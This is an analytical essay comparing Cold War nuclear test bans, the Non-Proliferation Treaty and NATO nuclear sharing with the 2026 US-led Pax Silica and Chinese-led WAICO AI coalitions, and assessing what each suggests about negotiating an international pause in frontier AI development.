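Such a small difference suggests that the two sides disagreed about more than the number. Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies, and he later wrote that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position." He was partly right about American motives, since Eisenhower had valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. The U.S. Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing whatever the inspection rules were, and their opposition could have led the Senate to reject a treaty.

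A partial ban avoided the dispute. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had increased both sides' interest in an agreement. Khrushchev rejected a partial ban until the late spring of 1963, then changed his mind. The three governments began final talks in Moscow on July 15 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on August 5. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal if, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* puts it, no radioactive debris went "outside the territorial limits" of the testing country.

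The table compares testing before, during and after the pause, mostly with figures from Burr and Montford.

| Period | United States, Soviet Union and Britain | France and China |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–1958 | 231 tests in the atmosphere | None |
| November 4, 1958 to August 1961 | None announced | France: 4 |
| 1961–1962, mostly after the pause ended | More than 200 by the two superpowers | France moved its tests underground |
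| After the 1963 treaty | None in the atmosphere, hundreds underground | France: 50 in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. China: 23 in the atmosphere by 1980 |

The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The Joint Chiefs supported it only on conditions that included continued testing, and the superpowers routinely tested underground. The Soviet Union alone conducted nearly 500 underground tests by 1990. The informal moratorium had stopped every kind of test by the three powers, but it lasted less than three years. The treaty endured, partly because it banned less and needed no inspectors.

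### China and the Soviet Union

France and China refused to sign the treaty and called it superpower hypocrisy. The three signatories had already tested hundreds of weapons in the atmosphere and could afford the more expensive underground tests. France was still developing its arsenal, and China had yet to test a bomb. China was also quarrelling with its ally, the Soviet Union, over the treaty.

American officials had long suspected that Moscow wanted a test ban partly to control its own side. A March 1958 State Department letter, published by Burr and Montford, suggested that a ban would help the Soviet Union "resist any pressure" from China for nuclear weapons. The CIA's 1961 estimate said that Moscow had used the moratorium as one of its arguments for refusing to help the Chinese program. China therefore had good reason to resent the moratorium, and the CIA judged that it had almost certainly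 pressed the Soviet Union not to agree to a ban.

The Sino-Soviet split was well under way before the test ban treaty. By mid-1960 the Soviet Union had refused to help China become an independent nuclear power and had withdrawn all its economic and military advisers. In July 1963, while British and American negotiators were in Moscow, a Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping was also there, attacking Soviet policy on a range of issues. Beijing saw Soviet participation in the test ban talks as directed against China. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, also believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate the Chinese.

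The treaty therefore deepened the split but did not cause it. The split may also have made the treaty easier to sign, because Khrushchev had less Chinese goodwill to lose than a leader still on good terms with China.

### Allies that would not join

Moscow and Washington disagreed about whether a country should answer for its allies' nuclear tests. Soviet diplomats in Geneva insisted that there were only two sides, and in 1958 they added British tests to American ones when they claimed the right to catch up. By 1961 Khrushchev was counting French tests too. Under that rule, the Soviet Union could demand as many tests as all its Western rivals combined, and a test by any one of them could give it a reason to resume testing. The American rule, that each country answered only for its own tests, left a gap because an ally outside the moratorium could in principle test a design and share the results.

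The 1963 treaty dealt with allies outside it by barring each party from causing, encouraging or taking part in a prohibited test anywhere. France's own tests therefore did not put the United States in breach, but American help with them would have. This rule was hard to apply. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes secret Pentagon programs to monitor French atmospheric tests, and State Department officials' fears that these programs might violate the treaty.

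Neither superpower found a good way to bring in an unwilling ally. The United States had secured Britain's cooperation in 1958 by offering weapons information, but such offers were awkward in a policy meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The Soviet Union withheld help from China, which tested its first bomb anyway in October 1964. The United States often protected France, which did some damage to America's own reputation. In 1961, for example, it abstained on a UN resolution to keep nuclear weapons out of Africa because a vote in favor would have implicitly condemned the French tests.

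Kennedy's officials also considered force against the Chinese program, and Harriman had instructions to find out whether Khrushchev would act jointly with the United States. Khrushchev did not take up the hint and said that China would become "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons. He may not have believed this, but helping a rival attack a communist state, even a troublesome one, would have been hard to explain to his other allies.

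In the end the superpowers went ahead without France and China. France stayed in NATO, as Glenn Snyder's argument about bipolar alliances predicts, but the Soviet alliance with China broke down even though China had no other superpower to protect it. The superpowers could tolerate both refusals because their arsenals were far larger and they could keep improving them through underground tests. Members of a pause in frontier AI development would find a refusal harder to tolerate. If they stopped all work on more capable models, an ally outside the agreement could catch up, and they would have to decide whether selling it chips or sharing existing models with it counted as taking part in its work.

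## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the dispute over sharing weapons with allies

The partial test ban of 1963 left countries free to own nuclear weapons. Earlier that year the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had told President Kennedy to expect eight more nuclear powers within ten years. Kennedy warned in public that without international controls there might be 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually responded with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on July 1, 1968. Until late 1966 the main obstacle to the treaty was a disagreement over West Germany. Washington hoped to keep it from building a bomb by giving it a part in a NATO nuclear fleet, but Moscow saw that fleet as the first step toward a German bomb.

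### A nuclear fleet for NATO

NATO already shared nuclear weapons in a limited sense. In December 1957 its leaders agreed to keep stocks of American warheads in Europe, and by 1960 thousands were there. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, explains that the warheads stayed in American custody. Allied forces could have aircraft, artillery and missiles designed to carry the warheads, but could arm them only after the American president released the warheads for use in war.

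An ally therefore had to trust the president to release them. That became harder after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957 and went on to develop missiles that could reach the United States. The Wilson Center describes how this vulnerability damaged the American guarantee. A president who used nuclear weapons to defend Bonn, the West German capital, might now lose American cities.

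The Multilateral Force (MLF) was meant to restore confidence. American officials told NATO of the idea in December 1960, and Kustnetsov's *The Multilateral Force debates* dates the first serious push for it to a meeting between Kennedy and Macmillan at Nassau in December 1962. From February 1963 the plan called for surface ships armed with ballistic missiles. Sailors from several NATO countries would crew each ship, under NATO's supreme commander, who is always an American. West Germany would pay 40 percent of the cost, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Germany and MLF*.

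Washington wanted to give the West Germans a greater say over nuclear weapons while keeping them from acquiring their own. It also wanted to prevent a separate European nuclear bloc. This worry had some basis, since in January 1963 President de Gaulle rejected the MLF for France and offered West Germany a part in the French nuclear force instead.

But giving West Germany a real say in a shared nuclear force alarmed the Soviet Union. In April 1963 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, predicted that West Germany would first try to replace the force's unanimous decisions with majority votes, which would remove the American veto. The West German defense minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, did talk openly of persuading the Americans to give up their veto once the fleet existed.

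### How the fleet held up the treaty

In October 1963 Khrushchev told his Warsaw Pact allies that he would not oppose NATO's nuclear sharing as long as a treaty kept nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Wladyslaw Gomulka, the Polish leader, objected vehemently and demanded that the treaty ban multilateral forces by name. East Germany supported him. A few weeks later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kennedy that Moscow would sign if Washington dropped the Multilateral Force (MLF).

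Khrushchev lost power a year later, accused among other things of giving way to the Americans on the treaty and of seeking a reconciliation with Bonn. Moscow's allies pressed the new leaders to be tougher. In December 1964 Gromyko said that the Soviet Union would regard the MLF "in whatever form" as a hostile act. Junior partners on both sides had made agreement harder, since Bonn wanted more access to nuclear weapons than Moscow would allow, and Warsaw and East Berlin wanted stricter terms than Khrushchev had been ready to accept.

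American officials could not tell whether the Soviet objections were sincere or an attempt to divide NATO. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, told Dobrynin that if the Soviets simply disliked NATO, "we could not help them." The settlement suggests that the Soviet fear of Germany was real, because Moscow accepted NATO's other nuclear arrangements once it was satisfied that West Germany would not control nuclear weapons.

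The MLF was also failing within NATO. France thought it would strengthen American leadership, and Britain disliked giving West Germans access to nuclear weapons in peacetime. The West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, made matters worse by saying publicly that Bonn and Washington could share weapons bilaterally if NATO did not agree. President Lyndon Johnson, who had succeeded Kennedy, warned him against it. In December 1964 Johnson ordered officials to stop pressing allies to join the fleet. He had the classified order leaked to a newspaper so that the Soviets and the MLF's supporters in the State Department would take notice.

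Britain then proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force built around British and American submarines and British bombers. Johnson thought it unworkable because anything that suited West Germany would be unacceptable to Britain, and vice versa. McNamara's substitute, in 1965, was a committee in which allies would help plan the use of nuclear weapons without owning any. Officials called this the "software" solution, as opposed to the "hardware" of a fleet. In September 1966 Erhard told Johnson that nobody expected hardware any longer, provided the German people knew what say they would have in nuclear strategy. That December NATO created a permanent Nuclear Planning Group with a seat for West Germany.

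### The wording of Articles I and II

The two governments had been exchanging treaty drafts since 1963. Alberque's account of the documents shows how the language on sharing changed.

| Date | Draft | Effect on sharing with allies |
|---|---|---|
| April 1963 | American draft of three articles, shown privately to Moscow | An explanatory paper kept the right to form a multilateral force |
| August 17, 1965 | American draft | Barred transfers "into the national control" of a non-nuclear state, which left room for a fleet under an American veto |
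| September 24, 1965 | Soviet draft | Barred non-nuclear states from participating in "ownership, control or use", which ruled out the MLF and perhaps existing arrangements too |
| March 21, 1966 | Amended American draft | Widened the ban on making, testing or acquiring weapons to cover military alliances, but did not satisfy Moscow |
| September 30, 1966 | Joint draft of Articles I and II | Barred transfers through a group of states and left out consultation, training and the basing of American warheads |
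| August 24, 1967 | Joint draft treaty | Settled Articles I and II but left Article III, on inspections, blank |

In October 1965 Spurgeon Keeny of the US National Security Council read the Soviet draft as a ban on NATO's existing arrangements. But he thought Moscow might drop that language if Washington gave up the Multilateral Force (MLF).

That is roughly what happened in New York in September 1966. On September 22 Rusk and Gromyko agreed to draft the two articles together. The next day the Soviet delegation publicly accused the West of leaving loopholes for West Germany, and Rusk protested angrily. Gromyko then conceded that the treaty should specify only what it prohibited and should cover warheads but not the aircraft or missiles that carried them. Over the following week Soviet negotiators dropped their proposed bans on "participation", on training and on the "emplacement" of weapons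 in allied countries. The Americans accepted a ban on transfers through a group of states, which ended any prospect of the MLF.

In the final text, Article I bars nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", and Article II bars other states from receiving or making them. An American warhead under American guard in West Germany had not been transferred, so it could stay. West German crews could train on aircraft built to carry it, as long as they had no live warhead. If the president released the warheads in a general war, the treaty would no longer apply.

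NATO governments wanted to know whether Moscow accepted this reading. On April 28, 1967, the chief American negotiator, William Foster, gave his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, a list of the allies' questions with the American answers. Roshchin took it without comment, and Soviet delegates did not raise NATO's arrangements again during the negotiations. Washington had hoped for this silence. Rusk had written that it would be hard to "pretend there was a treaty" if the two governments contradicted each other in public on a crucial point.

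However, the Soviet Union had stayed silent rather than consented, and Gromyko had reserved the right to return to the subject. In 2015 Russia accused NATO of violating both articles by training allied servicemen to use nuclear weapons and including them in planning. Alberque, who was working for NATO when he wrote his study, replies that this misreads the history. The documents support him on what Soviet negotiators knew and did not contest. But other governments had no part in the private understanding, and the United States made its answers public only on July 9, 1968, eight days after the treaty had opened for signature. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025) observes that the treaty's members increasingly discuss nuclear sharing when they review the treaty. The vague wording made the treaty possible but also allowed a later government to reopen the dispute.

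Negotiators did not agree on inspections until January 1968, largely because NATO's members disagreed about whether the International Atomic Energy Agency or Euratom, Western Europe's nuclear organization, should carry them out. The treaty came into force on March 5, 1970.

### American pressure on West Germany

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that American protection was not enough to keep West Germany from pursuing nuclear weapons, which it did between 1954 and 1969 while hosting hundreds of thousands of American troops. Many scholars think instead that allies of a nuclear power forgo the bomb because they feel protected. In Gerzhoy's account, an ally in danger wants both the guarantee and a bomb, because it can never be sure that its protector will still keep its promises decades later. To stop the ally from building a bomb, the protector has to threaten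 to abandon it if it goes ahead and promise to keep protecting it if it gives up. The threat works best on an ally that depends heavily on the protector's forces.

Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the evidence on West Germany convincing and cites Gerzhoy's count that twelve of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The twelve included West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, as well as Britain and France, which both built nuclear weapons. Guarantees therefore often failed to remove the desire for a bomb, but the count does not show that threats worked better. Gerzhoy's theory can explain Britain and France only if they depended less on American forces than West Germany did.

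It is also unclear how much reassurance has to accompany the threat. Miller notes that when Johnson abandoned the MLF, American assurances lost credibility and Bonn began to consider nuclear weapons again. This is an example of Glenn Snyder's alliance dilemma, because the concession that brought Moscow into negotiations revived an ally's fear of abandonment. The United States could risk the concession partly because West Germany had no comparably strong protector to turn to. France was the only candidate, and in the early 1960s Washington used threats of abandonment to suppress a joint French and German challenge to its leadership of NATO.

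Miller also asks why clients start nuclear programs if they can expect such pressure. He suggests that the United States lacked a credible reputation for punishing them until the 1970s.

Alexander Lanoszka disputes the importance of threats more directly. His book *Atomic Assurance*, as summarized in HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance*, covers West Germany, Japan and South Korea. Lanoszka agrees that alliances may not stop allies from seeking the bomb, but concludes that American coercion mattered less than people assume. He argues that the presence of American conventional forces reassured allies, and that economic or technological dependence on the United States halted their programs. The two explanations are hard to separate for West Germany, which depended on Washington in all these ways. Either way, the alliance gave Washington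 leverage over Bonn that it would not have had over a neutral country.

### Collusion between the superpowers

Some scholars describe the NPT as a cartel that the nuclear powers imposed on everyone else. Others describe it as a grand bargain, in which most states gave up the bomb in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. Coe and Vaynman combine these views, arguing that the superpowers coerced a few states while most complied willingly.

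Coe and Vaynman also explain why the superpowers were willing to work together against proliferation. In the 1950s each saw advantages in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons. Then France and China acquired the bomb and became more troublesome allies, and both superpowers concluded that nuclear-armed allies were a liability. By acting together, the superpowers shared the burden of enforcement, and neither had to fear that the other would exploit its quarrels with clients. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the two governments reached their understandings in private, sometimes disguised them, and made other states bear the burden. They support the argument with the record of the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it. Contrary to earlier studies, they conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially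 reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

The superpowers sometimes acted against proliferation outside their own alliances. According to William Potter and Sarah Bidgood's *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, in War on the Rocks, the Soviet Union discovered in August 1977 that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. It told the United States, probably at some risk to a spy in the South African navy. The United States confirmed the information and, with other Western governments, pressured South Africa into halting the preparations, though South Africa later built six bombs. The two superpowers cooperated on this while backing opposite sides in Angola's civil war.

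The superpowers also worked together to tighten export rules after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, found his West European allies "most troublesome" in the talks, as Jane Vaynman recounts in her review in Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), *Forum, No. 8*. France was slow to join, and West Germany had agreed to sell Brazil sensitive nuclear technology. American pressure slowed that deal, but West Germany did not cancel it. So a bloc leader could sometimes agree more easily with its rival than with its own partners, even those that depended on it for their defense.

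Historians have doubts about the theory. Leopoldo Nuti, in one of the reviews collected in Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), is not convinced that trouble with France and China brought the superpowers together. He thinks that once the Soviet Union could destroy the United States, both needed to stabilize Europe, which meant settling the German question. He quotes a Soviet diplomat as saying that the treaty was "directed against" West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. Cameron, in *What History Can Teach*, takes a middle position. He sees arms control as a joint effort to contain challenges to American and Soviet dominance, which both governments feared could lead to war between them. For the NPT, Nuti's explanation fits the drafting record better, since the negotiators spent three years on West Germany and very little time on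 anyone else.

Enforcement was also selective. The Soviet Union did not criticize India's test in 1974, when West Germany had already signed the treaty and India was useful against China. The United States tried and failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, then settled for asking them not to test or openly declare their weapons. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, said of Pakistan's program that Washington would "set that aside for the time being." Nuti concludes that both superpowers enforced the rule when nothing more urgent was at stake.

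*A subtle call to greatness* argues that holdouts from the treaty could evade pressure while there were two superpowers, and that the United States pursued a more robust policy after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States secured the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995. Collusion between rivals can also break down. Dalton, Hibbs and colleagues (2024) find that American and Russian cooperation on Iran and North Korea has been unraveling since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

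The number of nuclear-armed states is still far below the 25 Kennedy feared. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea is the only state to have built nuclear weapons despite promising in the treaty not to, as the Carnegie Endowment (2010) notes. But Kennedy was describing a world without any controls, and many countries had their own reasons not to build a bomb. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how much the superpowers' pressure on their allies contributed.

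### What the two leaders kept

The treaty recognized five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. *The Nuclear Club* explains that it set January 1, 1967 as the cutoff for joining the list. Other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, though they could withdraw on three months' notice. In return, Article IV promised access to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI committed the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. A conference after 25 years would decide how long the treaty should continue.

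Francis Gavin, who introduced the forum that included Vaynman's review, doubts that either superpower took those two articles very seriously. Article IV added little to existing policy. Verdier treats such benefits as bribes that persuade states to join, but Vaynman accepts the scholar Dane Swango's finding that the United States did not reserve its nuclear assistance for members. At the first conference to review the treaty, in 1975, non-nuclear states harshly criticized the lack of progress on disarmament, and some complained of "superpower collusion", a phrase political scientists adopted much later.

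The inequality also helped the treaty work. The United States could ask West Germany to go without nuclear weapons because it offered to defend West Germany with its own. Gavin points out that such guarantees required the protector to have more nuclear forces, not fewer. Both superpowers kept testing underground and building new weapons for two decades after 1968.

The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to enforce a rule that barely limited them. A pause in frontier AI would apply first to the United States and China, and would stop them from improving the systems they offer their partners. The NPT suggests that two rivals can cooperate to keep their partners from catching up, but it is not an example of either rival stopping its own program.

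## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. China's coalition, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is a treaty organization based in Shanghai that mainly offers developing countries training, technology and a say in technical standards. Both coalitions are less than a year old, and neither includes a written promise of defense. The United States and the Soviet Union, the two superpowers behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, led blocs that had such promises, along with joint military plans and foreign bases.

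Pax Silica's founding declaration is not binding, but the United States still tells members to keep their distance from China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The Chinese organization does have a treaty, but China says that those who sign it may work with anyone.

### The Pax Silica declarations

The US State Department launched Pax Silica on December 12, 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed the founding declaration that month: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* also names the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as signers, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* counts eleven. The counts may differ because some governments attended the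 launch and signed later.

About half of the later members joined in one week in June 2026, around a summit in Washington. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine new parties, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten, based on the State Department's list. The European Commission signed for the European Union on June 25, according to its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). ITIF counted 25 signatories by August.

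The founding declaration, which NE Global prints in full, is a short statement of intentions. Its signers "affirm", "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek", but it sets no deadlines or dues and creates no secretariat or procedure for settling disputes or withdrawing. The signers will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They intend to cooperate on investment security and to act together, where appropriate, against the "non-market policies and practices" of third countries. They also see a need to coordinate how they enforce their own rules for protecting sensitive technology.

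One sentence in the declaration comes close to an exclusivity rule. It says the signers seek to build and deploy "only trusted information networks", including fiber-optic cables and data centers, that are free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". The declaration does not name China, but a government that took this sentence literally would not let a Chinese company run its data centers. It could, however, still join a Chinese-led organization.

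The declaration also lists "frontier foundation models" among the technologies on which members should form partnerships. A pause would stop work on the successors to those models. Members could drop such partnerships without breaking a promise, because the declaration only encourages them. But a pause would be politically difficult, because governments that joined to share in the most advanced AI would have to accept that the bloc's leader had agreed with China to stop improving it.

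A smaller group of ten governments went further on November 15, 2026, signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a retreat in San Francisco. The group consisted of the seven original signers, India, Qatar and the UAE. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration as an effort to prevent the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology. The governments proposed working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. They imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The ten may be forming an inner circle within Pax Silica, but so far they have mainly agreed on topics for discussion.

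Pax Silica's funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent.

In August the department invited bids for a cargo-checking system called the Silicon Highway, which would begin in Panama. A single award could be worth up to $50 million. The system would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, verify shipments cryptographically, and use AI to flag those that look risky. Shippers who qualified would get faster processing. Bureaucracy Times had not confirmed by mid-November that anyone had won an award or begun work.

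This system could help a pause more directly than anything else Pax Silica has proposed. The parties to a pause would want to know where AI chips had gone, and a reliable record of sensitive shipments would give inspectors a place to start. But the United States designed the system to protect its own supply chains, and China would have little reason to trust records that only the United States and its partners controlled. China would probably need access to the data or a parallel system of its own.

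### The AI Opportunity Statement

Pax Silica also produced the AI Opportunity Statement, a separate text on AI policy that 35 countries had signed by August. According to ITIF, it concerns wider access to AI, faster development and deployment, and better digital infrastructure. In June, MLex reported that nearly three dozen countries had signed what appears to be the same text, which MLex summarized as a commitment to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations" on AI.

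A pause would be an unusually strict regulation of frontier AI, so it would go directly against the commitment. This commitment also has more signatories than the other. Pax Silica had 25 signatories at the time, so at least ten countries must have signed the statement without signing the founding declaration.

The statement would do little to prevent a pause if Washington wanted one. The United States sponsored it, and few other signers would hold Washington to a preference for growth if it decided that further development was too dangerous. A government can also favor light regulation at home and still accept an international limit on a few very large training runs, much as it can favor free trade and still ban the sale of nerve gas.

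The statement matters more while Washington does not want a pause. A signer that campaigned for one would have to explain why it had changed its position, and American officials could remind it of its signature. The statement may also make Beijing less confident that Washington would keep to a pause, since Washington has recruited other governments to a policy of faster development. This effect on Beijing is probably small, because Chinese officials can learn more from what American companies build than from the statement.

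### The treaty signed in Shanghai

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO on July 16, 2026. They included Russia, Pakistan, Laos, Kazakhstan and Indonesia, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reported that eight more countries signed on July 30 and 31: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

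The total reached 38 by mid-August. China's foreign ministry still gave the number as 38 on November 9, when its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said more countries would be welcome (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

The ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote international cooperation on AI and its governance, and to keep AI development "healthy" and "orderly". The agreement covers the organization's principles, structure, decision procedures and membership, according to a Chinese state television report in 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work with one another and supporting open-source software. That article comes from the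 RCC, a regional communications body to which six WAICO members belong.

Because the agreement is a treaty, governments have to approve it at home after signing. China's legislature ratified it on November 6 (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026), and Guo said China was the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted it later that month (Kazakov, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). Guo was still talking about getting the organization running, so in November it was largely not yet operating.

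None of the functions that Chinese officials and RCC describe would limit what a member may develop. According to the state television report, joining will not place unnecessary constraints on members' AI development. Washington makes a similar appeal with the AI Opportunity Statement. China and the United States are both recruiting partners by assuring them that nobody will slow them down, and either country would have to qualify that assurance if it later asked its partners to pause.

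Members can expect training, joint research, technical cooperation and help in finding suppliers that meet their needs. President Xi Jinping has promised 5,000 AI training places over five years, which would be about 27 a year for each of the 37 members other than China if divided equally among them. The offer is to developing countries in general, so a member that left would not necessarily lose access to these places.

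WAICO could still help support a pause. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that renounced nuclear weapons, and poorer countries might likewise accept limits on more capable AI systems in return for existing systems and training. WAICO could deliver those benefits because it was built for sharing technology. But China would first have to want a pause, and WAICO would need rules that it does not appear to have.

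### The demand to choose

The draft State Department letter that Il Foglio described in August stated that governments could not belong to both coalitions. It is unclear whether the department sent it, but by October the department was publicly making much the same demand. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, quotes the department's statement that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while "substantively engaging in initiatives that ...". The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence".

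The word "substantively" gives Washington some discretion. A government could argue that it had signed the Shanghai agreement but done little in the organization, and American officials could accept this if they wanted to keep the country in Pax Silica. The department also did not explain what would happen to a country that refused to choose.

The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", and that "AI should not be owned by major countries." According to the state television report, WAICO members remain free to cooperate with third parties. After the San Francisco meeting, the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the signers of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*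 (2026).

Beijing's openness is also a way to recruit members. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that China has to court third countries because it is building an alternative coalition, while the United States already has a strong network of allies. If that is right, China might become more demanding once it had more to offer. For now, it loses little by tolerating double membership, and doing so makes Washington look overbearing.

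Kazakhstan is the clearest test of the American position because it has joined both groups. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. The country has minerals that AI hardware requires and cheap electricity for data centers. This year its government signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving the American chipmaker Nvidia, to build a "data center valley". Local officials put Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan at a record $2.8 billion in 2025. The figures show why the government wants to keep both partners, though a ceiling for a planned project is not directly comparable with a year's actual investment.

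Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, said "We don't want this binary choice" and called the country's position "very precarious". Kazakhstan shares long borders with China and Russia and belongs to a Russian-led military alliance, so joining the American coalition was a greater departure from its existing ties than joining the Chinese one. In late October it was still in both. Until Washington penalizes a country for belonging to both, other governments may treat the American demand to choose as negotiable.

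### How rigid the blocs are

Five indicators roughly measure each bloc's rigidity, meaning how hard it is for members to leave or to deal with the other side.

| Indicator | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 1 of 25 signatories is also in WAICO | 1 of 38 signatories is also in Pax Silica |
| Exclusivity rules | No ban on joining other bodies in the founding declaration, but the State Department demands a choice | None announced. Chinese officials allow work with third parties |
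| Exit costs | No formal cost. A member could lose its "trusted" status and the chips and investment that go with it | Withdrawal from a treaty, and possibly some training and Chinese goodwill |
| Defense ties | The United States has mutual defense treaties with four of the other nine San Francisco signers: Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea | China's only formal defense treaty is with North Korea |
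| Trade across the line | China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Australia | The United States is the largest export market for Vietnam |

The small overlap between the two lists looks like strong evidence of rigidity. One list has 25 signatories and the other has 38, but only Kazakhstan is on both, which is 1.6 percent of the 62 signatories in total. If 25 and 38 countries had joined at random from the 193 members of the United Nations, about five would have ended up on both lists. An overlap of one or none would occur only about 2 percent of the time.

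But countries did not join at random. Washington recruited many countries with chip industries, capital or minerals, and Beijing aimed its offer at developing countries, so few governments would have had a strong reason to join both even if both leaders had encouraged it. The dates are also evidence against exclusion as the cause. Most of Pax Silica's members had joined by the end of June and nearly all of WAICO's by the end of July, before the draft letter became public in August. American diplomats may have warned governments privately before then, but the membership lists alone cannot show that.

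The figure is also fragile, because one more member of both coalitions would double it. It gives Dominica the same weight as Japan and counts the European Union, with its 27 member states, as one signatory. Repeating the count every few months would be more informative than a single count. If Kazakhstan left one of the coalitions, or if governments that wanted to join both stayed out of one, exclusion would become a much better explanation.

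Defense ties are probably the best evidence of rigidity, though they exist outside Pax Silica. Japan could leave the initiative without breaking any treaty, but it relies on American forces for protection against China and would worry about how Washington might respond. South Korea is in a similar position because of North Korea. Both countries also have large semiconductor industries, so some of the members that would find it hardest to leave are also ones Washington would need to help control the chip supply during a pause. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, attended the launch only as a guest, so Pax Silica's members do not cover the whole supply chain.

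Balance-of-threat theory partly explains which states joined which coalition. India and Israel joined Pax Silica, while their rivals Pakistan and Iran joined WAICO. This fits Walt's finding that regional states choose partners with their neighbors in mind, though Pakistan's and Iran's ties to China are much older than either coalition. Other members fit the theory badly. Vietnam and Georgia both joined WAICO even though it includes the neighbor each has most reason to fear. Vietnam has a long dispute with China over islands in the South China Sea, and Georgia fought a war with Russia in 2008.

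Schweller's point that states often join the stronger side for gain, without fearing anyone, fits these cases better than the idea that either country gave in to a threat. A simpler possibility, which also fits better, is that their governments thought membership required little of them and did not regard it as taking sides. Either way, a signature in Shanghai is weak evidence that a country would support Beijing in a dispute over a pause.

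### Hedging, open software and the countries in neither

Several governments, which Chan calls "swing countries", are hedging by keeping ties with both rivals to avoid depending on either. The Associated Press compares Indonesia, a founding member of WAICO, with Kazakhstan because of its natural resources. Older organizations also have members from both coalitions. India and the UAE signed in San Francisco, but both belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia.

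Most countries have joined neither coalition. If the 62 signatories were all UN members, 131 of the 193 would remain outside. Counting every EU country as part of Pax Silica would still leave more than 100 outside. This shows that the coalitions' reach is limited, but not how tightly they hold their members, since the Cold War blocs were rigid even though many countries joined neither.

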